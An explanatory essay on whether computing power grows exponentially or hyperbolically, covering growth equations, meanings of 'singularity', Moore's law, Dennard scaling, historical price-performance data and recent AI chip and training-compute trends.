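# Is the growth of computing exponential or hyperbolic, and what does the answer imply for human-level machine intelligence?

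## What exponential and hyperbolic growth are

For more than a century, computing machines have become faster and cheaper, and their memories have grown. Few people dispute this trend, but there is disagreement about the shape of the curve. If computing power grows exponentially, it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time, like savings at a fixed rate of interest. If it grows faster than exponentially, the growth rate itself rises over time. Hyperbolic growth is the extreme case, in which the rate rises so steeply that the curve goes to infinity at a finite date.

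Exponential and hyperbolic curves look nearly the same over a year or two. Over decades they diverge by orders of magnitude, and forecasts of when machines will have enough computing power to match people at intellectual work diverge too. The distinction also matters now because AI companies use AI systems to help build better ones. The Oxford researcher Ord explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that, under certain conditions, this feedback loop might make capabilities grow faster than any exponential.

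### Doubling times

The easiest way to tell the curves apart is by their doubling time, which is how long a quantity would take to double at its current rate of growth. A bank account that earns 1% a year has a doubling time of about 70 years, and an economy that grows by 3% a year has one of about 23 years. Both examples come from *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post by the computer scientist Ed Felten on the blog of CITP, Princeton's technology-policy centre. If the growth rate is rising, the quantity doubles sooner than its current doubling time implies.

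Charts of computing power almost always have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which each equal step upwards multiplies the value by the same factor, as in 1, 10, 100, 1,000. On an ordinary axis, all fast growth looks flat at first and then nearly vertical. On a logarithmic axis, exponential growth is a straight line, which is steeper when the doubling time is shorter. The line bends upwards if the doubling time shrinks and downwards if it lengthens.

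In an invented example, the doubling time of some measure of computing power was 4 years in 1950 and 2 years in 2000. The trend could reasonably continue in at least three ways.

The doubling time might stay at 2 years from then on. That is exponential growth.

The doubling time might halve again over the next fifty years, as it did over the last fifty, and keep halving at that pace, to one year in 2050, six months in 2100 and three months in 2150. This is double exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself rises exponentially. The doubling time never reaches zero, so the curve has a finite value at every date.

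The doubling time might instead keep falling linearly, by 2 years every half-century. It would then be 1 year in 2025 and zero in 2050. This is hyperbolic growth, and the curve has no finite value in 2050.

"Superexponential" covers both of the accelerating cases, along with any other growth whose doubling time keeps shrinking. A year in which the doubling time is 2 years contributes half a doubling, and a year in which it is 1 year contributes a whole one. Adding up the contributions from 2000 onwards gives the number of doublings under each assumption:

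| Year | Doubling time stays at 2 years | Halves every 50 years | Falls in a straight line to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 2010 | 5.0 | 5.4 | 5.6 |
| 2025 | 12.5 | 14.9 | 17.3 |
| 2040 | 20.0 | 26.7 | 40.2 |
| 2049 | 24.5 | 35.1 | 97.8 |
| 2050 | 25.0 | 36.1 | infinite |

By 2010 computing power has grown 32-fold on the exponential, 41-fold on the double exponential and 48-fold on the hyperbola. The scatter in real measurements can easily hide differences of that size, because the measurements come from machines of different makes, purposes and prices. By 2025 the growth factors are about 5,800, 31,000 and 165,000. By 2040 the hyperbola is more than a million times as high as the exponential.

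Past data are of limited help in telling the double exponential from the hyperbola. If the two curves pass through the same point in 2000, they differ by only a factor of 1.6 in 1950, even though both grow more than 100,000-fold over those 50 years. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) had the same problem with real records in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, where the rival curves clustered tightly over the years with data and diverged widely afterwards.

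The choice of curve affects both the forecast date and how much other uncertainties matter. Suppose a machine needs a million times the computing power available in 2000, which is about 20 doublings. The exponential reaches that level in 2040, the double exponential in 2031 and the hyperbola in 2027. If the machine needs a billion billion times as much, or about 60 doublings, the dates are 2120, 2070 and 2045. Mistaking one requirement for the other would therefore shift the forecast by 80 years on the exponential but only 18 on the hyperbola.

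A fourth shape, the S-curve, starts out roughly exponential and levels off at a ceiling. Its doubling time is nearly constant at first and then lengthens without limit. In the standard version, the logistic curve, the doubling time is only 11% longer at a tenth of the ceiling than at the start. It is twice as long at half the ceiling and ten times as long at nine tenths. The lower part of an S-curve therefore looks exponential, and there is little chance of estimating the height of the ceiling from data on that part alone.

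### Where the finite date comes from

One equation produces most of these curves:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the quantity that grows, dA/dt is its gain per unit of time, and k is a constant that scales that gain. The returns exponent, r, determines how much a larger A speeds up its own growth. When A doubles, dA/dt doubles if r = 1, quadruples if r = 2, and rises by only about 40% if r = ½.

For r = 1, the solution is A = A₀e^(kt), where A₀ is the starting value. This is exponential growth with a doubling time of 0.693/k. With k = 0.1 per year, A doubles every 6.9 years as long as the equation holds.

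For r = 2, the same starting value and the same k, the growth rate also begins at 10% a year. To solve the equation, move everything with A to one side, which gives dA/A² = k dt, and add up both sides from the start to time t:

1/A₀ − 1/A = kt, and so A = A₀/(1 − kA₀t)

The denominator shrinks over time and reaches zero at t = 1/(kA₀), here after exactly ten years, and dividing by zero produces the infinity. Going from 1 to 2 takes 5 years, from 2 to 4 takes 2.5 years, and from 4 to 8 takes 1.25 years. Because each doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … = 10 years. After nine years the exponential is at 2.5 and the hyperbola at 10, which gives little indication that the hyperbola will grow without bound in the tenth.

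Every r above 1 gives such a date. The doubling time then falls in a straight line, with a slope of 0.693 × (r − 1) years per year. In the invented record the slope is 2 years in 50, or 0.04, so r is only about 1.06. Each doubling of computing power therefore raises the percentage growth rate by about 4%, from 20% a year to 20.8%, for example. Compounded over every doubling, that is enough to make computing power infinite in 2050 under the formula. An r below 1 gives no such date, and growth is slower than exponential. With r = ½, A grows with the square of time, and with r = 0 it grows in a straight line. Doubling times are constant only if r is exactly 1, which economists call a knife-edge condition.

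Growth can have a shrinking doubling time without reaching infinity at a finite date. Double exponential growth is an example, but it is missing from the family dA/dt = kA^r, in which everything faster than an exponential does reach infinity at a finite date. This omission has misled people into thinking that any shrinking doubling time implies such a date. Ord shows why it doesn't. Under any rule that ties the speed of growth to the level of A, the time A takes to reach infinity is the sum of the times taken by each small step upwards, and this sum can be infinite even when growth is faster than every exponential. This happens with dA/dt = A log(A), whose solution is a double exponential.

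He also gives a simpler case, in which a measure grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the one after, and so on. The doubling time shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, and the measure has a finite value in every future month. Rising growth rates alone therefore show that growth is superexponential, but not whether it is hyperbolic. The equation also doesn't explain what kinds of feedback could push r above 1.

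### Moore's law, FLOP and price-performance

The 2-year doubling in the example matches Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Moore (1965) originally described a faster rate in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*. The number of components per chip at which each component cost least was then about 50 and had roughly doubled every year. Moore expected that rate to hold for at least ten years, which would bring the number to 65,000 by 1975.

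A decade later Gordon Moore, by then a co-founder of Intel, broke the growth down into its sources. According to Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, larger chips had contributed a factor of about 20 since the first planar transistor of 1959, and finer lines a factor of about 32, which together made 640. He attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to cleverness in the design of devices and circuits. He thought such cleverness could contribute at most another factor of four, so he expected the doubling time to lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade. Intel's *Press Kit* still describes the law as a doubling about every two years, with minimal rise in cost.

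On a logarithmic chart, Moore's revised line bends downwards in the late 1970s, whereas hyperbolic growth bends upwards. This does not settle how computing as a whole grows, because Moore's law describes the number of transistors, not how much arithmetic a machine does with them. Popular versions blur this distinction. Princeton CITP's post, for instance, gives the law as a doubling of computer speed and capacity every 18 months. The imprecision matters because over fifty years an 18-month doubling multiplies a quantity by roughly ten billion, compared with roughly 34 million for a two-year doubling.

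Computer arithmetic is usually counted in FLOPs, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single step such as adding or multiplying two numbers with a decimal point, and FLOP/s is the number of such steps per second. Speed alone can mislead, because a buyer with more money can order a bigger machine. Price-performance accounts for this by dividing speed, or storage capacity, by price in inflation-adjusted dollars. A $2,000 machine that does a trillion FLOP/s has a price-performance of 500 million FLOP/s per dollar. If next year's model has the same speed but costs $1,000 after adjusting for inflation, price-performance has doubled. Nagy and colleagues convert all their cost figures to 2004 dollars so that inflation doesn't distort the comparison.

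### Two things with the name "singularity"

Mathematicians use "singularity" for a point at which a function stops having a finite value. The equation for the invented record has a finite-time singularity at the year 2050. A technological singularity is instead a proposed historical event, a transition that accelerating technology, or machines more intelligent than people, would bring about. This usage goes back at least to 1958, when the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about "some essential singularity in the history of the race". The writer Vernor Vinge popularized it in 1993.

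Accounts differ on where the metaphor came from. Felten has Vinge borrowing it from mathematics. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, traces it to black holes instead, whose event horizon hides whatever lies behind it. The word has in any case spread well beyond either origin. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found nine meanings in the literature:

- accelerating change: technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it;
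- self-improving technology: better tools speed up the making of still better tools;
- intelligence explosion: smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop, an idea of the mathematician I. J. Good from 1965;
- the emergence of superintelligence, an intellect beyond the human level, by whatever route;
- prediction horizon: people today cannot foresee what lies beyond a certain point;
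- phase transition: a shift to a new form of organisation, for example one in which artificial minds succeed humanity;
- complexity disaster: growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability until a crisis comes;
- inflexion point: the middle of one great S-curve, where acceleration turns into slowing down;
- infinite progress: the rate of progress in some field goes to infinity in finite time.

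Only infinite progress requires a finite-time singularity, and Sandberg remarks that few, if any, people find it plausible. The one possible exception he names is the physicist Frank Tipler, in whose Omega Point theory information grows without limit as a collapsing universe nears its end. The other eight do not require infinite growth. For example, accelerating change is compatible with an ordinary exponential, and the inflexion point is when growth begins to slow.

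"Singularity" has both a mathematical and a technological meaning, and people have confused the two in both directions. Sandberg complains that critics assumed a technological singularity requires a mathematical one, then dismissed it as unphysical. That objection doesn't apply to most of the people it is aimed at, including Ray Kurzweil, the idea's most famous advocate. By Ord's account, Kurzweil preferred a double exponential because he could not see how a finite world would yield infinite knowledge. The opposite mistake is to find a hyperbola in a table of computer prices and conclude that its end date marks a turning point in history.

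An infinite value can be harmless. Ord's example is the mean time between failures, the average time a system runs before it makes a mistake. If a system becomes perfectly reliable on some date, this measure becomes infinite that day, while the share of correct answers reaches 100%.

### Equations that fail before their end date

Computing power cannot become infinite, so any hyperbola must stop fitting before its end date. One could fairly conclude that the hyperbola was wrong all along, and Felten comes close to this view. He knows of no theoretical reason to expect a literal singularity, and he holds that virtually nothing in nature or society grows superexponentially. Paul Christiano disputed the second claim in the comments beneath Felten's post, writing that world population once grew at 0.001% a year, then 0.01%, then 0.1% and then 1%. Those rates correspond to doubling times of roughly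 70,000, 7,000, 700 and 70 years.

Population is also the best-documented case of a hyperbolic trend that did not last. In *Doomsday*, a 1960 paper in the journal *Science*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot predicted that world population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for two millennia. According to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, they used 24 estimates of world population between the year 0 and 1958, and the best fit had a returns exponent of about 2. The exact day was a joke, since it was Heinz von Foerster's birthday, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. The paper's stated margin of error was five and a half years either way.

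The date has now arrived, and the number of people on Earth is still finite. Yet the equation did well for decades after its publication. Umpleby lists two later items about it in *Science*, "Is Doomsday on Target?" from 1975 and his own "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" from 1987. Willms finds that population was still ahead of the equation's curve in 1994, halfway to the end date. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) says that population fell behind from about 1993, but that the equation beat many demographers' projections in the 1970s and 1980s.

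Sandberg puts the end of the good fit earlier, at 1970. The dates may conflict less than they seem to, because a population that is above the curve can grow too slowly for many years before the curve reaches it. A hyperbola with an exponent of 2 that goes to infinity in late 2026 requires population growth of 1.5% a year in 1960, 3% in 1994 and 10% in 2016. Birth rates were falling over this period, and no human population could have kept up with the curve for long.

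Some economists reject hyperbolic growth models because they reach infinity at a finite date. In one model that Sandberg discusses, an exponent above 1 gives infinite knowledge at a finite future date, and an exponent below 1 gives zero knowledge at a finite past date. Its creators rule out both as implausible, which leaves only exponential growth, where the exponent is exactly 1. Sandberg replies that a simple model doesn't need to hold for all time. Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity also contain singularities, and physicists take these to mark where the theory stops applying. He would judge a growth model by how well it fits the past and present, and treat its end date as a hint that something outside the model must change the trend before then.

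Exponential models of real growth also hold only for a time. In Ord's account, real exponential growth usually obeys an equation with an extra term, dA/dt = kA − kA²/K, where K is the ceiling. While A is small, the extra term is negligible and a plain exponential fits almost perfectly. Later the term becomes large enough to flatten the curve into an S. Hyperbolic growth can also have a limiting term that is negligible at first. A hyperbolic model will probably fail at an earlier date than an exponential one, though not necessarily at a lower level.

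In the invented record, computing power grows enormously even if the trend ends before the infinity. Suppose the straight-line fall in doubling times stops in 2040, ten years before the infinity, for some physical or economic reason. Computing power would already have doubled 40 times since 2000, a trillion-fold gain. With a constant doubling time of 2 years, the same gain would take until 2080.

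## Measuring progress in computing speed and cost

Computing has no single growth curve because its progress can be measured in several ways: transistors per chip, clock speed, operations per second, operations per dollar, and operations per joule. All five rose quickly for decades, but around 2004 clock speed stalled while the others kept rising. A forecaster who extends the wrong measure can therefore be badly wrong even with the right type of curve.

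### Five measures of the same machines

Moore's law describes transistor counts, which are easy to look up. But doubling the number of transistors on a chip doubles the work it can do only if its designers use the extra ones effectively.

Clock speed is the number of cycles a processor completes per second, three billion for a 3-gigahertz processor. Some processors need several cycles for one instruction and others finish several instructions in one cycle, so two chips with the same clock speed can do very different amounts of work per second.

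Operations per second measure computing work more directly, but the result depends on which operation is counted. Adding two whole numbers is easier than multiplying two long decimals, and a processor can't do either while it waits for data from memory. Engineers therefore also time machines on benchmarks, fixed sets of programs that do tasks such as compressing a file or playing chess.

Price-performance, or operations per dollar, is the most important measure for estimating when people can afford a machine of a given power. Price must be measured as carefully as speed. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, gives an example from late 2005, when a Pentium 4 processor cost $218 and the Dell computer built around it cost $809. Price-performance is almost four times as high when calculated from the price of the chip alone as from the price of the whole computer.

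Operations per joule measure energy efficiency. A watt is one joule per second, so a chip's FLOP/s per watt equals its FLOPs per joule. Efficiency matters more for larger machines because they need more power and produce more heat that has to be removed.

Small annual differences between these measures compound. William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, found that computing power grew 10% a year faster than clock speed between 1938 and 2006, a gap of about 900-fold over the period. From 1982 to 2001, computing power grew 18% a year faster than Moore's law would indicate, a gap of about 30-fold. The order later reversed, and Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, found that the performance of CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers, has grown more slowly than a doubling every two years throughout their data, which begin in 1998.

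### Why clock speeds stopped rising

Clock speed is the clearest example of a measure that stopped growing exponentially. Rieber's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* dates the change to 2004 and notes that the number of transistors per chip kept growing exponentially afterwards.

The reason is heat. A transistor uses energy each time it switches, because it has to move a small electric charge. The power this takes is

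P = CV²f

where C is the capacitance (how much charge the transistor holds per volt), V is the supply voltage and f is the number of switches per second. In 1974 Robert Dennard, an engineer at IBM, and his colleagues worked out what happens when manufacturers shrink every dimension of a transistor, and the voltage too, by the same factor. If each length falls to 0.7 of its old value:

- the area of a transistor halves, so twice as many fit on the chip;
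- C falls to 0.7;
- V falls to 0.7, so V² falls to about half;
- f can rise by a factor of about 1.4, because a smaller transistor switches faster.

The power per transistor is then 0.7 × 0.5 × 1.4, or about half of what it was, so twice as many transistors give off the same heat as before. This is called Dennard scaling. While it held, each new generation of chips had twice the transistors and a clock that ran 40% faster, with no increase in power.

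Voltage was the limiting factor because a transistor is a switch that leaks a little current even when it is off. To stay fast at a lower supply voltage, it must also turn on at a lower voltage, and leakage grows roughly tenfold for every 0.1 volt reduction in that threshold. By the early 2000s, leakage was wasting a substantial part of a chip's power, and manufacturers could no longer reduce voltage in step with transistor dimensions.

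With V constant, the power per transistor is 0.7 × 1 × 1.4, about the same as before. Twice as many transistors in the same area then give off twice the heat, and after three generations the heat would be eight times as great. No affordable cooling system could have removed that much heat, so chip designers stopped raising clock speeds once they reached a few gigahertz.

Transistors kept shrinking, and designers used the additional ones to add more cores, which are complete processors on the same chip. Two cores do twice the work of one only if someone can split the work between them. Heat limits this approach too. At fixed voltage and clock speed, heat per unit of area still rises by a factor of 1.4 (0.7 × 2) per generation, so some of the chip has to stay idle or run slowly. Engineers call the idle part dark silicon, and Rieber considered it a threat to the trend in price-performance.

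The benchmark scores that Coyle and Hampton collected show the change. "Speed" scores, which measure how long a machine takes to finish one task, began to improve more slowly after 2005. "Rate" scores, which measure how many tasks it finishes in a given time, kept improving at their old pace until about 2015, because extra cores let a machine work on more tasks at once. Whether progress slowed in 2005 therefore depends on which score is used.

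Forecasters did not predict the stall in clock speeds. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil extended the clock-speed trend to 2016 using projections from the chip industry's 2002 roadmap. According to Rieber, actual speeds fell well short of those projections.

### The record from 1850 to 2006

Nordhaus compiled the most careful long series, covering 253 devices from the nineteenth century to 2006. He measured speed relative to a person who takes 7 seconds to add two five-digit numbers and 80 seconds to multiply them. For machines up to about 1944, he used the time they took to do an addition. For the next three decades, he relied mostly on a formula by Kenneth Knight of RAND that combines word length, memory and calculation time. For modern machines, he used benchmarks. He calculated cost by spreading each machine's price over its working life, at 2,000 hours of use a year, and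 adding running costs.

By 2006, according to William Nordhaus's "Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing," computers were about 2 trillion times as fast as a person with pencil and paper. The cost of a calculation had fallen by a factor of 7 trillion in constant dollars and 73 trillion relative to wages. The paper's abstract gives a slightly wider range for the improvement, from a factor of 1.7 trillion to 76 trillion.

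A chain of such different tests could easily drift over so many orders of magnitude, so Nordhaus checked it. He had a 1.7-gigahertz Dell computer do a trillion additions, which took 315 seconds, and 100 billion multiplications, which took 60. By this direct test, the Dell was 470 billion times as powerful as manual calculation, close to the chained index's figure of 410 billion. Over short periods the choice of benchmark matters more. Two popular tests of personal computers, applied to the same 30 machines over the same eleven months, gave improvements of 24% and 38% a year, and Nordhaus never found out why they differed.

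His regression gives these average rates for the price-performance of computers, here converted to doubling times:

| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 1.01× | more than 100 years |
| 1945–1955 | 1.57× | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 1.53× | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 1.44× | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 1.24× | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 2.10× | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 1.84× | 1.1 years |

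Growth sped up sharply around the Second World War, most likely in 1944, and again in the mid-1980s. Between these two accelerations the doubling time lengthened, and Nordhaus left the cause open. The average growth rate doesn't show these changes. *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus 2001), an earlier version of the study, reports that computing power grew by 55% a year from 1940 to 2001, a doubling time of about 1.6 years.

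The figure for the years before 1945 is uncertain. When Nordhaus compares typical machines from each period instead of running a regression, he gets growth of around 3% a year, or a doubling time of 23 years. He considers his estimates reasonably reliable for only 12 of the 32 technologies from before 1940, and estimates for a single early machine can differ by a factor of three. Progress was almost certainly slow, though. In a 1946 contest in Tokyo, an abacus champion beat the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in four rounds out of five. The addition tasks took an average of 75 seconds on the abacus and 120 on the calculator.

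In his Turing Award lecture, *What Next?*, the database researcher Jim Gray (1999) measured price-performance as operations per second times bits per operation, divided by the price of the system. He saw three growth curves, with price-performance doubling every 7 years from 1890 to 1960, every 2.3 years from 1955 to 1985, and every year after that. These shrinking doubling times look like steady acceleration.

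Yet Gray and Nordhaus have almost the same total number of doublings. For 1890 to 1960, Gray's first rate gives 10 doublings and Nordhaus's rates give about 10, nearly all of them after 1945. For 1955 to 1985, Gray has 13 and Nordhaus has between 14 and 15. They differ in where they divide the record. Gray's first era averages half a century of near-stagnation with fifteen years of very fast growth, and his second averages out the slowdown before 1985. The same history can therefore look like a doubling time that shrinks from era to era, which resembles a hyperbola, or like two sudden jumps with a slowdown between them, which does not.

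Later in the lecture, Gray attributes the yearly doubling in his last era to hardware that improved by 60% a year and software that improved by 40%. With hardware alone, doubling would have taken about a year and a half. If a chart includes software gains only in its final section, that alone will make it bend upwards there.

### Kurzweil, Tuomi and the word "exponential"

Kurzweil's chart, the best-known version of this record, plots calculations per second per $1,000 on a logarithmic axis. The version in *How to Create a Mind* (2012) runs from 1900 to 2010. Rieber could not find the sources of its data or establish whether Kurzweil had adjusted for inflation. The inflation problem is minor, since US prices rose roughly 25-fold over that time while computing improved by a factor in the trillions. Rieber also compiled a separate, inflation-adjusted series from an academic dataset and hardware-review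 sites, and it too showed a continuing exponential trend.

The researcher Ilkka Tuomi disputed, in papers from 2002 and 2003, that computing had grown exponentially at all. Kurzweil replied by comparing a computer he used at MIT in 1967, which ran a quarter of a million instructions per second and cost several million dollars, with one he had recently bought for $2,000, which ran a billion per second. He wrote that if Tuomi was right, these machines "never really existed". He took Tuomi to be claiming that the trend was linear.

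According to Rieber, Tuomi had not claimed this, and he and Kurzweil meant different things by "exponential". Tuomi meant growth with a constant doubling time, while Kurzweil used the word loosely for growth by many orders of magnitude that looks roughly straight on a logarithmic chart.

Price-performance rose 8 million-fold between Kurzweil's two machines, if the first cost $4 million and the second came 35 years later. That is 23 doublings of about a year and a half each. But two points give only an average growth rate, and an exponential, a hyperbola and an S-curve can all pass through them. More points help less than one might expect, because the vertical axis of such a chart covers about fifteen powers of ten, so a machine ten times better than the trend appears only a fifteenth of the chart's height above the line.

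Tuomi has the stronger argument if "exponential" is taken in the strict sense, because the postwar doubling times in Nordhaus's table range from 0.9 to 3.2 years. Forecasters need the strict sense, since another 20 doublings would take 19 years at the fastest of those rates and 64 years at the slowest. Kurzweil's claim that "every aspect" of information technology grows exponentially was too broad even in the loose sense, because clock speeds stalled. The prices of some kinds of memory have not followed a single exponential either.

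### The slowdown after 2005

Coyle and Hampton, at Cambridge University's Bennett Institute, set out to extend Nordhaus's series to 2022. They matched benchmark scores for CPUs to the chips' prices and did the same with arithmetic speed for GPUs. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip with thousands of simple arithmetic units that work in parallel. It was once mainly a component for video games and is now the standard chip for AI. Converted to doubling times of price-performance, their results are:

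| Period | CPUs | GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2005 | 1.5 years | no data |
| 2005–2015 | 3.4 years | 2.1 years |
| 2015–2022 | 21 years | 3.7 years |

The conversion is necessary because Coyle and Hampton report growth in base-10 logarithms, while Nordhaus uses natural logarithms. Growth of 57% a year would appear as "19.5%" in Coyle and Hampton's units and "45%" in Nordhaus's. If the published percentages are compared directly, progress seems to collapse, but most of the drop comes from the change of units.

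The slowdown was real, but the 21-year doubling time overstates it. That figure is an average over four benchmarks. On one, which times single tasks in floating-point arithmetic, the cost of computing rose by about 15% a year after 2015. Without that benchmark, the doubling time is closer to 8 years. Coyle and Hampton suspect that demand from AI had raised the price of chips that are good at floating-point work, and that shortages during the pandemic raised it further. If so, part of the slowdown came from the chip market rather than the technology.

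They date the slowdown to the mid-2010s and say there was none earlier in the century. This fits their rate scores, which showed no slowdown until 2015, but not their price data, in which the doubling time for CPUs had more than doubled by the decade after 2005.

Coyle and Hampton also show that the measured rate of progress depends heavily on how CPUs and GPUs are combined. GPUs improved faster than CPUs, so an index that gives GPUs more weight slows down less, but nobody has good data on what the weight should be. They tried three sets of weights. If GPUs made up 1% of use in 2006 and their share grew by 10% a year, the combined doubling time after 2015 is 16 years. If the share grew by 30% a year, it is 3.6 years. With weights from the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, it is about 5 years.

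Switching from one class of machine to another partway through a data series can distort the trend in either direction. Nordhaus calculated that an IBM supercomputer with a list price of $50 million in 2002 cost 34 times as much per operation as a Dell personal computer of 2004. A series that switched from supercomputers to personal computers at that point would gain five doublings in two years, most of them spurious. Plotting both kinds of machine over the years when both were on sale would reveal the problem. A gap between them would mean that the switch had added growth that did not come from improvement in either kind of machine.

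### AI chips and the format of numbers

Speed comparisons between AI chips can also mislead when the chips use numbers of different lengths. The FP32 format uses 32 bits per number, enough for about seven decimal digits, while FP16 uses 16 bits and FP8 uses 8. Neural networks tolerate low precision well, so chip designers have added circuits that do many more operations per second on shorter numbers.

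Nvidia's P100, from 2016, does about 10.6 trillion FP32 operations per second. Its H100, from 2022, does 67 trillion in FP32, about 990 trillion in FP16 and 1,980 trillion in FP8. In FP32, speed grew 6-fold in six years, a doubling time of 2.3 years. A chart that plotted the P100 in FP32 and the H100 in FP8 would show a 187-fold gain and a doubling time of under ten months. Both points would be correct, but the extra gain would come from the change of format and from specialised circuits.

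One remedy is to use a single format, as Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) does with FP32, though this leaves out the faster, less precise formats. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on trends in AI, reports in *Trends in machine learning hardware* that the FP32 speed of GPUs for machine learning doubled every 2.3 years, their speed per dollar every 2.1 years and their speed per watt every 3 years. Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* found the same pace in 16-bit arithmetic, with extra gains from new formats and from tensor cores, which are circuits for the matrix multiplications in neural networks.

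The other remedy is to multiply operations per second by the number of bits in each, as Gray did in 1999. The H100 then scores the same in FP8 as in FP16, because in FP8 it does twice as many operations on numbers half as long. Tensor cores still count as progress, but a shorter format alone does not. This is too strict for someone whose neural network runs equally well in FP8, since the extra operations are useful to them. It is probably the fairer choice for a comparison across decades.

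Epoch AI uses the second method for its newest estimate of price-performance, which covers 24 AI chips and weights each by how much buyers spent on it. From 2023 to the end of 2025, performance per inflation-adjusted dollar grew by about 49% a year (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), a doubling time of 1.7 years. Growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, and then price-performance roughly doubled within a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's new Blackwell generation. Three years of data containing one such jump are not enough to tell whether the underlying trend is exponential or something faster. But a longer comparison gives a similar pace. Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and has roughly 200 times the performance, which makes it 37 times as cost-effective, a little over five doublings in about nine years.

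The doubling time of 1.7 years is well below the 3.7 years that Coyle and Hampton found for GPUs after 2015, but this does not establish that progress has sped up again, because the two series measure different things. Coyle and Hampton's uses FP32 and covers many kinds of GPU, whereas Epoch AI's covers specialised AI chips, each in its fastest format.

### Prices in a shortage

The price of an AI chip is harder to measure than its speed. In a shortage, a card with a list price of $700 might sell for $1,400, so using the list price gives twice the price-performance that buyers got. But using the prices buyers paid makes price-performance drop during the shortage and jump when it ends, even though the technology neither got worse nor suddenly improved.

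Price-performance can rise even when a chip has not improved. Epoch AI estimates that an H100 cost $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025, so its price-performance rose by a quarter after inflation. Epoch AI works mostly from reported transactions because few AI chips have an official list price.

Profit margins have a similar effect. In late 2025, Google's TPU v6e had 2.5 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300 in Epoch AI's data. But Google designs the TPU for its own use, so its price is what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the GB300's price includes Nvidia's profit. If Nvidia halved its prices, the performance per dollar of its chips would double without any engineering progress.

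### Operations per joule

Measuring energy efficiency avoids the difficulties with prices. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reports that the efficiency of leading AI chips doubles every 2 years, with the H100 performing up to 1.4 trillion FP16 operations per joule. Epoch AI's overview *AI energy use* still gives a rate of roughly 40% a year in 2026. The FP32 efficiency of machine-learning GPUs doubled more slowly, every 3 years, so the number format matters here too.

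Vendors use more flattering measures. According to NVIDIA's *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt*, six generations of its chips have raised the output of AI models per megawatt a millionfold. At 40% a year, a millionfold gain would take 41 years, longer than the company has existed. The two rates measure different things, because NVIDIA counts the output of a running AI model, which also benefits from shorter number formats, faster memory and better links between chips.

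There is a case for broader measures, because AI chips often sit idle until data arrives. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that, by this index, the world's capacity to run AI agents (AI systems that work through long tasks on their own) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. Both figures are valid, but a trend plotted with one measure should not be extended with data from the other.

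### Growth that money buys

The steepest curves in AI are not price-performance curves. They describe total computing power, which also grows when companies spend more.

The 16-bit performance of the leading AI supercomputers, for example, grew 2.5-fold a year in the years up to early 2025, doubling every nine months. Their hardware cost grew 1.9-fold a year, so performance per dollar improved by only around 30% a year. Of every ten doublings in performance, seven came from larger budgets and three from better price-performance. Their power requirement doubled each year. The largest of these machines in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had cost an estimated $7 billion and needed about 300 megawatts.

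Training compute has grown faster still. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train frontier language models has risen 5-fold a year since 2020, and the cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year. Training compute per dollar has therefore grown about 1.43-fold a year, close to the separate estimate of 1.49-fold for the price-performance of AI chips. Nearly four-fifths of the doublings in training compute came from higher spending, on more chips or longer training runs.

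| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Energy efficiency of leading AI chips | 1.4× | 2 years |
| Performance per dollar of AI chips, since 2023 | 1.49× | 1.7 years |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months |
| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months |

The first two rows cover technology and prices, and the last two also include budgets. Budgets can grow very fast for a while, and their growth can also slow abruptly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that the AI company Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Sales of AI computing power grew about 6-fold in 2023, after ChatGPT set off a rush for chips, and have grown 2.5-fold a year since. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically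 significant and may only reflect a lull between two generations of chips.

A chart of the largest machines can bend upwards simply because companies are spending a growing share of their money on computing. Dividing computing power by cost tests for this, and in AI it removes most of the growth. At the current pace, training compute will rise another millionfold in less than nine years. If budgets and the length of training runs stopped growing and price-performance kept improving at its recent pace, the same rise would take 34 years.

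## Measuring progress in memory and storage

Kurzweil's claim covered "every aspect" of information technology, so it should hold for memory as well as processors. It seemed to through most of the 1990s, when the capacity of memory chips and disks doubled about every year and a half. Growth in both has slowed a great deal since then, and in 2026 the price of memory chips rose several-fold.

### Kinds of memory and ways to measure them

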